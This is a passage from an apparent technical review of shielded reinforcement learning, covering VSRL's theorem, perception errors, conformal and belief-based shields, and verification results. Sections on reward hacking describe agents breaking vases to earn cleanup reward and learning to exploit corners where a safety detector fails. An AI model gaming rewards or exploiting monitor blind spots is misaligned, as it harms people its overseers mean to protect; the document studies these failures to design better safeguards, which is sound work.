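If the car's policy proposes acceleration with probability 0.6 and the shield replaces it with a randomly chosen action, the counterpart policy coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. The counterpart behaves exactly the same without a shield as the original policy does with one, so both earn the same reward on average.

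The general case works the same way. In $E'$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\sum_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi'(a \mid s)\,T(s,a,s') \;+\; \Big(\sum_{a' \notin A_\varphi(s)} \pi'(a' \mid s)\Big)\,\frac{1}{|A_\varphi(s)|}\sum_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} T(s,a,s')$$

Collecting the terms for each permitted action gives $g(\pi')(a \mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$, which is the counterpart's transition probability in $E$. The same rearrangement works for the rewards.

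Now let $J$ be the expected return, $\pi_*$ the best permitted policy in $E$, and $\pi'_*$ the best policy of any kind in $E'$. Then

$$J_E(\pi_*) = J_{E'}(\pi_*) \le J_{E'}(\pi'_*) = J_E(g(\pi'_*)) \le J_E(\pi_*)$$

The two equalities come from the matches between policies. The inequalities hold because $\pi'_*$ is the best policy in $E'$ and $\pi_*$ is the best permitted policy in $E$. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. An agent that finds the best policy in the refined environment therefore earns as much as the best permitted policy in the original one. If one policy earns 5 points more than another in $E'$, its counterpart also earns 5 points more than the other's in $E$, so improvements during training carry over to the original environment.

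For three of VSRL's tasks, the monitor also uses speed and heading, which a single image doesn't show. If the policy network receives only images, it has less information than the monitor, but this doesn't reduce its reward. It can always propose acceleration, because the shield replaces the proposal when the car is going too fast. Without a shield, a permitted image-only policy could accelerate near a hazard only if that was acceptable at every speed the car might have.

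### Having a best policy and finding it

In their 2020 preprint, Hunt and colleagues claimed as a theorem that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, the same algorithm combined with VSRL converges to the best permitted policy. Their proof shows only that the best permitted policy is also the best policy in the refined environment, not that the algorithm converges to it.

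The refined environment is a different and possibly harder learning problem. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 5 steps by driving through a flower bed or in 40 steps by going around it. An algorithm that explores with random moves may soon find the short route by chance and perfect it. If the monitor keeps the robot out of the flower bed, the same algorithm may never reach the goal, and then it has no reward to learn from.

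The version published in 2021 drops the convergence theorem and proves only the correspondence. In it, Hunt and colleagues write that an algorithm's existing guarantees carry over if they don't rely on specific properties of the original environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, makes a similar claim on the condition that the shield stays fixed. Retraining the object detector halfway through training changes the refined environment, so a guarantee for the old one no longer applies. Even with a fixed detector, PPO with a neural network has no general guarantee of finding the best policy.

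The effect of a shield on learning therefore has to be tested by experiment. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields often reduce the experience an agent needs, especially when rewards are rare, because the agent avoids unsafe parts of the environment and gathers more experience in safe ones. Shields can also slow learning, because overriding actions limits exploration and some experience of unsafe states may help the agent learn its task.

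### Faulty detectors and cautious monitors

The correspondence doesn't depend on the monitor being right. It would hold even for a monitor that rejected every left turn on a green background, as long as the rule stayed fixed and always permitted at least one action, since otherwise the formula for $g$ would divide by zero. Safety, however, does require correct perception. If a detector misses the coyote, the monitor permits running into it, and policies that do so keep their reward like any others.

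A faulty detector is especially risky when breaking the rule earns more reward than obeying it. In Road Runner, for example, the bird can score more by dying to collect seed than by surviving. If the detector regularly fails in one corner of the screen, the agent can learn to go there and die. The theorem implies that this may be the best policy in the refined environment.

Even with perfect perception, the monitor rejects some harmless actions because it allows for measurement error. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a point moving along a line towards an obstacle. If each of the two measured positions can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/2$, the measured gap can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, so their monitor keeps that gap larger than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 20 cm, a robot can't come within 20 cm of a wall even when its detector is exactly right. It would do no damage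 at 15 cm, but the monitor can't detect that the measurement is exact.

### Four kinds of objective

How much reward a monitor rules out depends on where the reward comes from. Some rewards come from objects that the safety model leaves out, like the bird seed in Road Runner. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has to avoid buildings. Its safety model can omit the delivery address to stay smaller, and the policy can still learn to fly there from its own observations. Under a hard constraint, this omission doesn't reduce the reward the policy can get, because the address doesn't affect which actions are safe.

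Under a risk budget, omitting an object from the symbolic state can reduce reward. Suppose a bird may take a 5% risk of dying in each run. In half of the runs, a valuable seed lies beyond a gap, and jumping the gap carries a 10% risk. A policy that jumps only when the seed is there has an overall risk of 5%, within the limit. But if the symbolic state omits the seed, a shield like that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has to assign the same 5% budget to runs with and without it. It then lets the bird jump only half the time when the seed is there, so the bird misses half the seed it could have collected within the limit. This is why their theorem about preserving the best safe policy needs an extra condition on what the symbolic state leaves out. A hard constraint avoids the problem because there is no permitted risk to divide.

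Other rewards partly conflict with the rule. When seed lies just beyond the coyote, the monitor rejects the direct route but allows a detour around it. If the detour takes 20 extra steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted value of a 100-point seed to about 82 points. The policy can compare this with the value of going for other seed and choose whether to take the detour.

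The loss can be larger when the monitor has to guard against unlikely events. In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package in a grid world where the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. They compared shields that limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The zero-risk shield, a hard constraint, forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward, although most flights through the passage between the buildings would end well. The other two shields let the drone use the passage, slightly further from the walls than the route an unshielded agent chose. The agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with the zero-risk shield.

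Some rewards can be reached only through actions the monitor rejects, so more training won't recover them. In the example with the 20 cm margin, a robot can't dock at a charger 15 cm from a wall if it measures the distance correctly. The designer has to move the charger, improve the detector so that a smaller margin is enough, or write a different rule for docking. Sometimes the loss is intentional, as with the points the bird could earn by dying. The theorem applies to both cases, so someone has to review the rejected actions and judge whether the agent should have been able to take them.

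Finally, some harms are missing from the safety model, such as falling rocks on a new level of Road Runner. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can't prevent what its model leaves out. Only the reward discourages these harms, so all the difficulties of choosing penalties return, including the agent's violations during learning.

Random replacement can undo some of what the agent has learned about such harms. Suppose a rock is falling just above the bird and the coyote is on its right. The policy chooses left 90% of the time, right 5%, down 5% and never up. The monitor rejects "right" and substitutes left, up or down with equal probability, so the bird moves up into the rock about 1.7% of the time. Masking would leave the probability of "up" at zero. In the refined environment, the agent has a reason to stop proposing "right", because doing so sometimes sends the bird into the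 rock, but it has to learn this from experience.

### VSRL's results on four tasks

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL on four tasks in which the agent learned from images. The first, XO, is their version of the game that Garnelo and colleagues used for symbolic reinforcement learning. The agent gains 1 point for each X, loses 1 for each O, and loses 0.01 at every step, which encourages it to finish quickly.

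In the cruise control task, a car has to stay a fixed distance behind another without hitting it or falling too far back. In goal-finding, the agent starts at a random position and has to reach a green circle without touching red ones, and the episode ends if it touches one. In pointmesses, the agent collects blue Xs, called pointmesses, among obstacles before going to a goal.

The table gives the median results of at least four training runs. "Reward" is the final return for an episode, and "unsafe actions" is the total over training.

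| Task | PPO reward | VSRL reward | PPO unsafe actions | VSRL unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal-finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

VSRL earned 83% more reward than PPO in cruise control and 45% more in XO. The shield only rules out policies, so it can't raise the highest possible reward. PPO must therefore have stopped short of the best policy in both tasks, and the shield made a good one easier to learn. In cruise control, the reward and the safety rule largely agree, since a car that keeps the right distance also avoids collisions. Hunt and colleagues note that a safe and optimal policy is very easy to learn there.

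VSRL's gain in reward on XO is less certain because it appears only in the published paper. In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues reported a reward of 10.5 for both VSRL and PPO, and 7,500 unsafe actions for PPO. The figures for the other three tasks are the same in both versions, and so is VSRL's count of zero unsafe actions.

XO is nevertheless the clearest evidence that the policy can pursue rewards outside the safety model. The Xs are the only source of positive reward, and the monitor has no information about them. A VSRL agent that earned 10.5 or 14.5 points must have learned to locate the Xs from the image.

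What the zeros mean depends on how Hunt and colleagues counted unsafe actions. They use "unsafe actions" and "safety violations" for the same total and don't define either more precisely. If an action counted as unsafe whenever the monitor would reject it, VSRL would score zero automatically, even with a poor detector. If the simulator counted actual collisions, a zero would also be evidence that the detector worked. The second reading seems more likely, because they write that VSRL explored each environment without encountering any unsafe states, despite errors in the detected positions. This statement also matters because a median of zero would still allow violations in a minority of runs.

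Both agents did poorly on goal-finding and pointmesses. Hunt and colleagues say these tasks are difficult because hitting an obstacle ends the episode. But by their own description this happens only in goal-finding, and VSRL's agent never hit an obstacle in either task, so its weak results must have another cause.

Perhaps navigation is hard to learn from images. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 64-by-64-pixel images to test PPO and three algorithms that limit average cost. In five of its eight environments, none of the four, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy. In the other three, all four earned less reward from a robot's-eye view than from numerical measurements, and even less from an outside view of the scene, which is the kind of view VSRL's tasks use.

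The two navigation tasks add little evidence about which objectives a shielded policy can pursue. The small differences in reward suggest that the shield did little harm, but the agents had barely learned the tasks, so they had little reward to lose.

### Reward hacking in pointmesses

Pointmesses tests reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that its designer didn't intend. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and is replaced by a random number of new pointmesses, which the agent can collect for more reward. IBM's *vsrl-framework*, the code that accompanies VSRL, includes what appears to be the same task with a robot vacuum, which has to clean up messes without breaking vases and then return to its charging station. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can earn more by breaking a vase and cleaning up the pieces.

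Cleaning robots have been a standard example of such problems since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper lists negative side effects and reward hacking among five problems that can lead to accidents (Sodhani, 2018). The vase illustrates both, because a robot might break it through careless cleaning or break it to earn the reward for cleaning up.

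Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each mess it cleans up and loses 0.01 for each step. If a broken vase leaves three messes on average, and cleaning them up takes 60 steps, then breaking it gains the robot 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. A designer relying on a penalty would have to set it above 2.4, and higher for a vase that broke into more pieces. A monitor that keeps the robot away from vases doesn't require this calculation. The robot could earn the extra 2.4 points only through actions the monitor rejects, so the best policy in the refined environment cleans up the original messes and returns to the charger.

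The experiment is a limited test of this design. PPO committed 3,819 unsafe actions but finished with a return of −0.25, so it had not learned to profit from the obstacles. VSRL's agent never hit an obstacle, but it also finished with a negative return. The result confirms that the shield blocks this form of reward hacking, but neither agent was capable enough to show how a shielded agent performs when a capable unshielded agent would have exploited the reward.

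The shield also blocks only the loopholes that involve modelled hazards. A robot vacuum might tip over a plant pot that isn't in the detector's list, or empty its own dustbin onto the floor and start again. Neither involves a vase, so the monitor permits both, even though the reward actively encourages these unmodelled harms. By the correspondence theorem, such policies keep all their reward, and an agent that can't break vases may learn them instead.

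### Later experiments with rewards outside the safety model

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) trains shielded agents on two tasks whose rewards depend partly on things the safety rules omit. In one task, the agent controls a pump in a mine, using measurements instead of images. The pump has to run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The agent also pays for electricity, whose price switches between 1 and 4 and isn't covered by the safety rules.

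A fixed controller derived from the rules had an average return of −850 during training. A deep Q-learning agent whose shield enforced both rules obeyed them in every episode and did better, with a return of −807. The shield allowed it to pump before the water was high, for instance while electricity was cheap. An unshielded agent with the same learning algorithm had a return of −883 and broke the rules in every episode. All returns are averages over ten runs.

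PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns, also satisfied the rules during training in this task. Its average return of −755 was higher than the shielded agent's, but its results varied so much between runs that this advantage is uncertain.

The other task was the Atari submarine game Seaquest, which the agents learned from images. Alshiekh and colleagues had found that a shield for this game left the score unchanged. Georgescu and colleagues made the oxygen run out faster, so surfacing in time became more important. Their rules cover the submarine's oxygen and depth and the depths of waiting divers, but not the sharks and enemy submarines, which the agent can shoot for points.

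Each agent trained for up to 10 million steps, with five runs per method. Unshielded PPO earned an average of 142 points during training and avoided running out of oxygen in 19% of episodes. With each of four shields, PPO never ran out of oxygen and earned between 224 and 377 points. Since running out of oxygen costs the submarine a life, the shields probably gave the agents more time to score.

PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, which also limits average cost, kept the submarine supplied with oxygen too, but earned only about 20 points. Georgescu and colleagues attribute this to very conservative policies. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because these two methods came from a different software library and used different settings, and PPO-Lagrangian began training with a heavy weight on violations.

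Agents earned the highest reward under the crudest shield, which considered only the remaining oxygen. They earned the lowest under a shield that also considered the submarine's depth and could therefore be less restrictive about oxygen. If the best policy under less restrictive rules is at least as good, the agents with the second shield probably hadn't come close to the best policy it allowed. The comparison isn't exact, because the second shield also had rules about reaching divers, but it suggests that after 10 million steps, how easily agents learn under a shield can affect their score more than how many actions it permits.

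In Seaquest, the agent earns points by shooting enemies, but they can also destroy its submarine. The safety model doesn't cover this danger, so only the reward teaches the agent to avoid them. Georgescu and colleagues measured safety by oxygen alone, so an agent could lose every game to enemies and still have a perfect safety record.

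## What happens when perception is wrong

VSRL's monitor checks a list of positions that a detector has read from an image, so its safety depends on how far that list can be from the truth. Hunt and colleagues assume a fixed limit. If $o_i$ is the true position of object $i$ and $\psi(s)_i$ is the position the detector extracts from image $s$, then for every object in every image

$$\|\psi(s)_i - o_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

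### A margin for position errors

If the limit holds, the monitor can subtract the largest possible error from the measured distance before it applies the rule. The car approaching a stop sign at 6 m/s needs 9.375 m to accelerate safely. Suppose its camera measures 9.6 m. Without this correction, the monitor would permit acceleration. But if the measurement can be wrong by 0.5 m, the sign may be only 9.1 m away, so the monitor must block acceleration unless the camera measures at least 9.875 m.

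This margin keeps the car safe but can leave it without a permitted action. Suppose the camera reads 9.9 m when the sign is really 9.4 m away. The car accelerates for half a second, covers 3.25 m and reaches 7 m/s. It is now 6.15 m from the sign and needs 6.125 m to stop, so it can still stop in time. If the next reading is 0.5 m too low, the camera reads 5.65 m, and the monitor subtracts the margin to get 5.15 m. Even full braking would be too late at that distance, so the monitor permits no action.

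The monitor in Hunt and colleagues' worked example tests braking like any other action, so here it would reject every action, including braking, even though the car can still stop in time. This breaks VSRL's assumption that a safe action is always available. The stop-sign controller from the FOSSIL paper would still let the car brake.

### What the safety theorem covers

The conclusion of VSRL's theorem is that the extracted state is safe at every step. Extending this to the real car requires a limit on detection errors. If the extracted distance is always greater than ε and never wrong by more than ε, the true distance is always positive. Without that limit, a detector that always placed a stationary hazard in the far corner of the screen could meet the theorem's formal conditions while the agent drove over the real hazard.

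The theorem also requires each extracted state to follow from the previous one according to the equations of motion. A detector whose error varies from image to image can break this condition even if the error stays within ε. If the detected position of a parked car jumps back by 30 cm, no run of the model produces that movement. A proof about the true position that treats the detected position as an input with error up to ε would avoid this problem, but that would be a different theorem from the published one.

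In the 2020 preprint, Hunt and colleagues called all their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In the 2021 paper, they call the assumption about detection errors strong, because nobody has a method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within ε and there is no compelling evidence that detectors fail only in this way. They keep the assumption because small position errors are common and because no safety guarantee is possible without some limit on how perception can fail.

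The later assessment is more accurate. Testing can support such a limit but can't prove it. If a detector's error stays within ε on 5,000 randomly chosen test images, we can be 95% confident that its error exceeds ε on less than about 0.06% of similar images. An agent that trains for a million steps could still encounter up to about 600 of these larger errors, even if its images resemble the test images.

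### Errors that a margin can't absorb

If the detector misses an object, the monitor has no position to add a margin to. The preprint also assumed a known upper limit on the number of objects, but that limit doesn't show whether the detector missed one. If there can be at most three hazards and the detector finds two, the third may be absent or undetected.

The limit applies only to real objects, so it does not rule out false detections. A false detection usually just makes the monitor too cautious, but it is dangerous if the detector mistakes something else for the agent, because the monitor then calculates every distance from the wrong place.

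Swapping two objects' identities can be dangerous even when the detector locates both perfectly. In the Road Runner example, the coyote is 30 units to the bird's right. If the detector confuses the two, the coyote appears to be on the bird's left. The rule against moving right no longer applies, and the bird can run straight into the coyote. The swap puts each object's estimated position about 30 units from its true one, and a safety margin large enough to cover that error would keep the bird from going almost anywhere.

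Hunt and colleagues note that a designer can substitute a more detailed description of how a detector fails. Suppose images arrive every tenth of a second and the detector never misses a hazard in more than three in a row. If the hazard moves at no more than 5 m/s, the monitor can assume it is within 1.5 m of where the detector last found it. This covers short gaps in detection, but the limit of three images is as hard to verify as ε.

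### Sets of possible states

Engineers can measure how often perception errors occur even when they can't prove a limit on them. Scarbro and colleagues' conformal shield does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a network's single best guess with a set of plausible answers.

The method needs calibration images, which have known true states and which the network hasn't trained on. For each one, the engineer records the probability the network gave to the true state, then chooses a cutoff that the true state reached in a fraction 1 − α of the images, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new image, the prediction set $\bar S$ contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, then

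$$\Pr[\text{true state} \in \bar S] \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the cutoff is 4%, and the network gives an aircraft a 70% probability of being on the centre line of a taxiway, 25% of being slightly left of it and 3% of being far left. The set contains the first two states. If $\Delta(s)$ is the set of actions that an ordinary shield permits in state $s$, the conformal shield permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set:

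$$\hat\Delta(\bar S) = \bigcap_{s \in \bar S} \Delta(s)$$

If the image could show a position on the centre line or one slightly left of it, and turning left is acceptable only from the centre line, the shield blocks the turn. A clear image usually leaves few possible states, so most actions remain available. When the image is blurred, there are many possible states, and there may be no action that is permitted in all of them.

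Scarbro and colleagues tested the idea on the taxiing task, replacing the aircraft with a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. They put the robot at random places on a taxiway and saved 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They used 60% of the images to train the network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. At each step, the agent could go left, right or straight ahead, with a small chance of moving in a direction it hadn't chosen. It failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far.

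The underlying shield calculated risk over the next five steps and permitted actions with a risk of at most 10%, 20% or 30%. The researchers combined each limit with coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. They used the test images to count how often each prediction set appeared for each true state. A model checker then calculated the probability of failing, getting stuck or continuing successfully for runs of up to 30 steps.

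The agent was generally less likely to fail with the conformal shield than with a shield that treated the network's best guess as certain. At 95% coverage, it also completed more runs. At higher coverage levels, it completed fewer because it was very likely to get stuck, and some of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended early. The cutoff for high coverage also depends on very few images. At 99.5% coverage, the standard method allows only three of the 825 calibration images to fall below the cutoff, so a few unusual images can make every prediction set larger.

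### From one image to a whole run

At 95% coverage, about one image in twenty produces a set without the true state. If these misses were independent, the chance of getting through 30 steps without one would be $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. At 99.5% coverage, it would be 86%. But misses may not be independent, since low sun could cause several in a row. A miss also doesn't always cause an accident, because the remaining actions may be safe anyway.

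The 95% coverage is also an average over all images. Suppose 2% of the calibration images show the edge of the taxiway and the network gets all of them wrong. Overall coverage can still be 98%, even though it is zero at the edge, where a mistake is most dangerous.

How much these failures matter depends on which images the agent sees, and the shield affects this by changing the agent's actions and the places it visits. Calibration data might come from an unshielded agent that moves at random. If the shielded agent spends more time near the edge, its coverage may be far below the average measured on that data. In reinforcement learning, each policy update changes the mix of images again.

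Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent, recalibrating, and repeating the process. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want, which covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. They leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

### Keeping track of every possibility

The conformal shield treats each image separately, as do Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shields. But an aircraft that was on the centre line a moment ago can't suddenly be at the edge of the taxiway, so earlier observations can help correct a bad reading.

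Methods that use this history usually model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of the state itself, and the probability of each observation depends on the state. For an agent with a camera, the observation can be the output of its vision network.

A cautious way to use the history is to keep a list of all the states the agent could be in. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, the agent turns its old list $B$ into a new one:

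$$B' = \{\,s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B,\ \text{and } O(z \mid s') > 0\,\}$$

A state goes on the new list of possible states if the agent could have reached it from a state on the old list and the state could have produced the observation. This calculation requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent safe whichever listed state it is in.

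The number of possible lists doubles with each additional state, so 50 states allow about $10^{15}$ lists. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the work by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. They build a shield for each part, including the neighbouring cells the agent might enter, and allow only actions that every shield permits. They prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if the parts cover the whole environment and the model includes every possible transition.

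In one test, the agent had to cross a grid with hidden traps and could observe only whether it was in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. On a 10-by-10 grid, dividing the problem cut the time to build the shield from 598 seconds to 55. On a 20-by-20 grid, a single shield wasn't finished after 100,000 seconds, while the divided one took 1,605. Across the experiments, unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield had none. The divided shields made learning somewhat harder. With them, 75% of training runs succeeded, compared with 90% under a single shield, though both reached 95% after training.

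These were grid worlds with known observation rules and no images. To use the method with a vision network, an engineer would have to list every output the network might produce in each state. Networks can misread almost anything, so a complete list might include nearly every output for every state. Observations would then rule out almost no states, and the set of possible states would grow until no action was safe in all of them.

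*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports the same problem with a list-based shield on TaxiNet, a version of the taxiing task with error rates from a real vision network. The shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

### Beliefs and uncertain error rates

A belief avoids this collapse by giving each state a probability, so a possible but very unlikely state need not block an action. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$:

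$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The sum is the probability of being in $s'$ after the action, based on the previous belief alone. $Z(o \mid s')$ is the probability that the vision network outputs $o$ in that state. Scarbro and Mangal cite work by Schäfers and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) that updates beliefs from images in this way, using a learned model of how uncertain perception is.

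The error rates in $Z$ come from a limited number of images. If a network correctly recognises 90 out of 100 images of an aircraft on the centre line, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Scarbro and Mangal therefore give each probability an interval and keep a range of beliefs.

In their worked example, there are two states, and the agent considers the first 40% to 60% likely. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 70% to 90% in the first state and 20% to 40% in the second. The lowest possible probability of the first state is now

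$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 54\%$$

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in the first state, a shield that requires 60% certainty blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 73% and permit it.

With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield keeps only an upper and a lower limit for each state's probability. These limits include every belief that the intervals allow. The approximation can therefore block extra actions but can't permit an action that the exact calculation would reject.

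Let β be the required probability that an action is acceptable in the true state, and let ρ be the probability that an acceptable action keeps the agent in the safe region. If all the intervals contain the true error rates, then

$$\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \ge (\beta\rho)^H$$

The engineer chooses how confident to be that the intervals are right, and higher confidence requires wider intervals. With β = 0.95 and ρ = 1, the formula guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. In TaxiNet simulations with these values, the agent avoided failure in 66% of runs.

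Unlike conformal coverage, this guarantee doesn't depend on which states the policy visits, because each state has its own error rates. But those rates must stay within their intervals. Intervals calculated from images taken in sunshine account for the uncertainty of a small sample, but the error rates in rain could fall outside them.

The belief update also treats errors in successive images as independent once the state is known. Suppose there are two equally likely states, the agent stays in one of them, and the network is right 90% of the time. If dirt on the lens causes the same wrong answer three times in a row, the agent will assign a probability of 99.9% to the wrong state.

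### How much safety comes from stopping

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. The table shows results for TaxiNet and for Obstacle, a grid with 50 states and only three possible observations. They tried a range of thresholds for each shield, and the table shows results for the threshold with the fewest failures. They drew the network's error rates at random from the intervals.

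| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | Stuck | Finished | Obstacle: failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Interval beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The sampled version tracks up to 500 possible beliefs, which is faster but can overlook the worst one.

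A shield can have a low failure rate because the agent rarely moves. To check for this, one can compare each shield with a baseline that uses a more permissive shield on some runs and leaves the agent parked on the rest. On TaxiNet, using the single-belief shield on 72% of runs would match the interval shield's failure rate of 25.5%, but about 39% of runs would end stuck or parked. Only 21.5% do with the interval shield, so it is a real improvement there. On Obstacle, the matching baseline would leave 82% of runs stuck or parked, compared with 80% for the interval shield, so nearly all of the interval shield's extra safety comes from stopping more often.

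Scarbro and Mangal also ran the conformal shield on the taxiing task, using the task's original perception data. At its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. With the interval shield, 32% of runs failed and 46% got stuck on the same data. Using the interval shield on 39% of runs and parking for the rest would give the same failure rate as the conformal shield, but only 79% of runs would be stuck or parked. This supports Scarbro and Mangal's view that the conformal shield reduces failures mainly by blocking most runs. When they chose settings to complete as many runs as possible, the conformal shield completed 25% of runs and the single-belief shield completed 38%.

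Chance may account for some of these differences. With 200 runs, a failure rate near 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points. On TaxiNet, the failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34% when the interval shield's threshold increased from 0.90 to 0.95, although a stricter threshold should generally make the agent safer.

More elaborate shields weren't always better. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the observations almost identified the state, and every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs. In Refuel, a grid world with limited fuel, the shield that used only the latest observation completed about 97%. Shields that tracked beliefs could eliminate failures, but only by leaving many more runs stuck. The full interval calculation was too slow for both tasks.

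A stuck agent can take another picture. This helps if the first error was a fluke, but much less if the error has a lasting cause, such as a dirty lens. During learning, frequent stops also give the agent less experience in situations where its perception is poor.

### Deliberately altered images

Error rates measured on ordinary images are a poor guide to how often a detector will fail when an attacker can choose the image. Small changes to pixels, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can completely change a neural network's output, and an attacker could use them to make a detector miss a hazard. The "adversarial" setting in Scarbro and Mangal's experiments selects the worst error rates within the measured intervals and doesn't alter any images.

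Earlier work on making reinforcement learning robust to such attacks mostly tried to protect the total reward. An agent can earn a high reward and still crash occasionally, so *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024) certifies safety separately. Because safety depends on the true state, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than on pixel values, the paper uses partially supervised reinforcement learning, in which the true state is available during training, for example from a simulator. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic.

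Wu and colleagues developed two ways to train policies against altered images. In their experiments, this training improved certified safety while keeping rewards high and predictions of the true state accurate.

Hunt and colleagues recommend applying tools from this field to VSRL's detector. If a tool proved that no small change to an image could move a detected position by more than a set distance, it would support part of the ε assumption. However, the proof would cover only images close to those the engineers had checked, and a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume changes far more pixels than such proofs typically allow.

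### Verifying the policy and the camera together

Another approach is to prove that the policy network itself is safe, including its response to images. This is difficult because nobody has an equation for what a camera will see from each position. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. The generator produces an image $g(s,z)$ from the vehicle's state $s$ and a list of numbers $z$ representing lighting, road texture and other variation.

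The verification method assumes that every real image is within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for the same state. Starting from one state, a verification tool calculates a set containing every state the vehicle could reach within $K$ steps, for all values of $z$ and all image differences up to ε. If every state in this set is safe, the real vehicle will stay safe for those $K$ steps.

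Ma and colleagues repeat this for $N$ randomly chosen starting states. If the tool verifies $V$ of them, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

With 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 3 percentage points, so verifying 1,900 of them would guarantee a probability of 92%. Ma and colleagues call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it is statistical about the vehicle's starting state but covers the worst case for the camera's images.

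They also make the policy easier to verify by adding a loss that penalises policies whose reachable states spread far from the lane centre, and by concentrating training on the starting states that are hardest to verify. Nothing blocks unsafe actions during this training, so the method provides evidence about the finished policy but doesn't replace a shield for an agent that is still learning.

In a preprint with the same title, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested policies on simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following and a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The policies performed about as well as those from three safe reinforcement learning methods and had much higher guaranteed probabilities of safety. Part of that advantage is expected, because the training directly targeted the quantity the researchers measured.

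The generator in these tests produced greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. This resolution may be enough to show where a lane runs, but a distant pedestrian could occupy less than one pixel. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that higher resolutions need further research.

The assumption about the generator is as hard to establish as VSRL's assumption about the detector. Researchers can compare generated and real images for a sample of situations, but the theorem requires them to match for every state and every environment. If a child runs into the road and the generator has never produced a picture of a child, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also requires exact knowledge of how the vehicle moves. The conformal and interval shields do too, although they allow random movement if its probabilities are known.

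## What happens when the dynamics model is missing or wrong

A shield can make an agent less safe even when every sensor reading is correct. In the Car Racing task that Yang and colleagues used, the car must stay off the grass, and the symbolic state records only whether there is grass in front of the car, to its left and to its right. On two tracks, PPO without a shield had violation scores of 0.60 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a VSRL-style shield and perfect sensors, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.67. Yang and colleagues report the average increase of 0.18 as 18% more violations, but it is about 31% relative to PPO's average score.

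Yang and colleagues blame the missing information about the car's speed and inertia. Without it, their monitor could not predict how the car would move, even though it had the location of the grass.

### A true description that leaves out too much

In Car Racing, if there is grass on exactly one side, the monitor rejects turning towards that side and accelerating. It always permits braking and doing nothing. A slow car that does nothing rolls a little further along the track, but a fast one may slide onto the grass. The three facts can be the same in both cases, so the monitor treats them alike.

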